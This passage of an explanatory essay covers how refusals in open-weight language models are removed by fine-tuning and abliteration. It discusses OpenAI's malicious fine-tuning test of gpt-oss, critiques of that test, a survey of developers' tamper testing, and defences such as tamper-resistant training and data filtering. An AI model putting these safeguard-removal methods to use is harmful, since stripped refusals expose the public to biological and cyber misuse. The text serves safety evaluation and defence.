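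OpenAI sent this five months after academics had measured how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, and one month before Arditi and colleagues announced the refusal direction. OpenAI gave no source for the statement about safeguards and mentioned only its own tests. The statement is about "system-level" safeguards, which usually means filters and monitoring, so strictly it does not cover trained refusals. But OpenAI had already let outsiders fine-tune the refusals out of GPT-4, so it is unlikely to have expected them to last in a model that anyone could download.

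OpenAI did not think this mattered much yet, because it did not consider even its best models especially risky. For a future dangerous model, it suggested making the outside world more resilient, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and did not propose sturdier refusals. It also gave a practical reason for keeping its main models on its own servers. It and Microsoft had recently cut off state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which would have been impossible if the hackers had held the weights.

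### How OpenAI attacked its own model

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals" or to make them as harmful as possible. OpenAI could not then add protections or withdraw access.

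Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tested for this before the release. The developers of recent open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. The paper criticises this common practice because the refusal rate describes only the version the developer publishes, and a determined attacker will use an altered one.

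The team, all at OpenAI, imitated the attack they expected and called it malicious fine-tuning. They trained the larger model to stop refusing, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology or in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Academics had removed Llama 2's refusals for under $200, so this test was far more demanding than checking whether refusals could be removed.

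They wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High" capability as defined in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below that level. To find out how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with open models, they also compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open models from China.

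### What the altered model could do

The refusals were easy to remove. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model performed about as well as before on standard tests, such as a set of hard science questions.

Refusal rates are a poor guide to the danger of an open model, as one biology result shows. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the estimated human expert level of about 20%. However, the three Chinese models did about as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss once the researchers had got around their refusals.

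The altered model did worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and still scored below the experts after extra training on that skill. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. On four more tests, which the team ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1.

In cybersecurity, malicious fine-tuning did not clearly improve the released model's performance on hacking exercises. The model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. None of the models tested could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

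OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### Objections to the study

The team fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm, but not the other open models it was compared with. This difference makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, so it does not undermine the conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

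A more serious problem is that "adds little" is a weak standard. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and their scores helped to show that it added little. If every developer has to show only that its model is not much more dangerous than the last one, a series of small steps could make open models very dangerous without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. The reassuring result on hacking was also soon out of date. A year later, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks on the Chrome browser in Anthropic's tests.

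"Worst-case" may also be an overstatement. The researchers concede that they had little specialist training data and gave the model only simple tools. They did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, was one of three outside reviewers of the method, along with SecureBio and Daniel Kang. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The threat model also left out better-funded actors, such as a biology company that might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and then publish the result for others to build on.

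METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had not published its criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The missing criteria matter because o3 was already close to the threshold. It had outscored the experts on three of four biology tests, falling short only on laboratory procedures, so the verdict on gpt-oss seemed to depend heavily on that test. Outsiders cannot tell whether gpt-oss stayed below the threshold by a wide or narrow margin.

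The review was not fully independent, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft, though it says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from the three reviewers.

### What OpenAI expected by August 2025

Unlike the March 2024 comment, the study by Wallace and colleagues cites outside work on removing refusals. This includes academic papers, such as the 2023 study by Yang and colleagues, and "uncensored" models that anyone could download, such as an abliterated version of a small DeepSeek model. By then, at least some OpenAI staff knew about the community's models and treated them as a sign of what would happen to OpenAI's own.

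OpenAI already knew from its own models that the method worked. It says in the model card that it had used the same extra training to make helpful-only versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent, released the month before, and that it found the approach "highly effective". Anthropic's helpful-only assistants of 2022 had never learned to refuse, whereas OpenAI was removing refusals from models after their safety training, as outside researchers had done in the fine-tuning studies of 2023. The card doesn't date the first such model, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI was doing this before those studies appeared.

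How OpenAI decided whether to release gpt-oss is stronger evidence of its expectations than any single sentence in the model card. It assumed that a capable attacker would remove every refusal, and asked whether the model would be acceptable without them. It still trained gpt-oss to refuse, which was consistent with that assumption because most people and businesses use a model without modifying it, and the refusals still work for them.

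### What other developers reported

Casper and colleagues looked for similar evidence from other companies. Of the organisations that released new models in 2025, they chose the ten whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face, and read the documentation for each one's most popular 2025 model. The survey is current to mid-October 2025.

| Developer and model | Choosing training data for safety | Testing the model after tampering |
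|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | No mention | No mention |
| Google, Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
| GSAI-ML, LLaDA-8B | No mention | No mention |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Dedicated section | No mention |
| LG, EXAONE Deep | No mention | No mention |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | Paragraph | No mention |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron Nano | Paragraph | No mention |
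| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Paragraph | Separate paper |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering, or releasing it in stages as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have used these techniques without reporting it. They may also not use them, or may be waiting for versions that work. Waiting could explain the lack of tamper-resistant training but not the lack of tests, because any company that can build a chat model can fine-tune a copy of it to stop refusing and see what it will then do.

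Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA published separate filter models to run alongside their chat models, but the filters protect only people who choose to use them.

The survey does not include Meta or Mistral, and it predates newer models such as GLM-5.3. Bengio and colleagues report that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, commits the company not to release a model that reaches its "High" level and to stop developing one that reaches its "Critical" level. The rule against release does not depend on the model refusing harmful requests, but it protects people only if Meta assesses the model with the changes an attacker could make. Bengio and colleagues list such frameworks from 12 developers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are not among them, but they may have their own policies, since the list covers only some of the companies that signed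 an international set of safety commitments.

These documents don't show whether the companies knew how easily people could remove their models' refusals. By 2025 hobbyists had uploaded thousands of uncensored models to the same website that distributed the originals, so the companies probably knew.

### Training models to resist tampering

Academics did more work than developers on making safeguards last. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed tamper-resistant training. The developer simulates attacks during training, as in *Self-Destructing Models*, but does so to make the model's safeguards survive them.

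That December Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published a critique of claims that such safeguards are durable. As Young summarises it, small changes to an attack's setup can reverse the result. One co-author, Peter Henderson, had worked on the same kind of defence in *Self-Destructing Models*.

Durability is hard to test because a durable safeguard must resist every attack someone might try, and researchers can test only a few. An attacker needs just one method of fine-tuning that works, even if the safeguard survives nine others. Researchers also tend to test their own defences against attacks similar to those used in training.

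Casper and colleagues found that designers often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than these numbers suggest, but it is still wide. Defences that lasted longer tended to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

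A defence against fine-tuning may also do little against other kinds of tampering. Young cites a test in which attackers abliterated versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights instead of fine-tuning them. The attacks succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on versions with such defences, and 99% of the time on one with none.

### Making refusals harder to find

Other researchers designed defences specifically against abliteration. One method, extended-refusal fine-tuning, spreads the signal for refusing across many tokens, because refusals depend heavily on the opening of a reply. According to Young, abliteration lowered the refusal rates of models trained this way by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.

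Another method randomly blocks the refusal direction during training, so the model learns to refuse without it. This cut the success of attacks by about 95%. A third plants false signals that lead removal tools to the wrong direction. In one Llama 3 model, it reduced the success rate of an attack with Heretic from 88.7% to 18%. A related defence, designed on the assumption that attackers will remove the refusals, trains the model to answer most dangerous requests with false information.

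These results are much better than those of ordinary safety training, but most of the methods work by disrupting the search for a refusal direction. Young points out that they may lose their value against tools that do not search for one, and by 2026 Heretic's default method no longer did. Spreading refusal over more of the reply does not necessarily protect it from fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tried recovery training with a similar aim in 2024, and harmful fine-tuning could still undo it.

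### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences, except the one that gives false answers, try to stop a model from outputting information it has learned. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning that information at all, so an attacker who removes the refusals still has to train the model on the subject. That takes more than the ten examples that can be enough to change whether a chat model answers.

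This is why the models in *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study that filtered material on biological threats from the training data, resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning on that subject. Casper and colleagues report that filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model, but discarded many harmless documents. Casper and his co-author Kyle O'Brien also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so their favourable view of filtering is not independent.

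OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The researchers concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

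The two results do not necessarily conflict. Halving the material on a subject, rather than removing nearly all of it, can still leave a model a lot to learn from. The model in *Deep Ignorance* was also much smaller, with 6.9 billion weights compared with 117 billion in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering.

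Even after thorough filtering, the models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put a source containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper, in the prompt. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore be able to look up much of what it never learned. It may search less effectively than a model that did learn the material, as novices usually do compared with experts, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this on large models. Some other training methods did stop models from using sources in the prompt, but attackers could undo them by tampering with the model.

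Filtering is also suited only to harms that require specialist knowledge. A model can write hate speech or a scam message without training on rare documents. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so removing it would make a model less useful to both. And a developer has to choose its filter before pre-training. If the filter misses something important, the developer may find out only at the end of a long and expensive training run, and have to start again.

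### What the expert reports recommend

In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called techniques for reducing risks from open-weight models "immature". In the full report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards in general had improved over the previous year, but that there were "fundamental limitations" to how thoroughly anyone could safeguard an open-weight model. They considered careful selection of training data useful for making open models that lack harmful capabilities and resist harmful fine-tuning, though filters make mistakes and are hard to apply on a large scale. They were less confident about training a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge, because the forgetting may not last and can damage other abilities.

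According to the NPR article carried by WXXI News, the report also recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before releasing it, and notes that sites such as Hugging Face can restrict access to models trained for harmful purposes.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for anyone assessing the worst-case risk of an open-weight model to analyse the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Testing does not itself make a model safer, but if the altered model is dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private, as Meta's policy requires at the "High" level, or remove more of the dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model.
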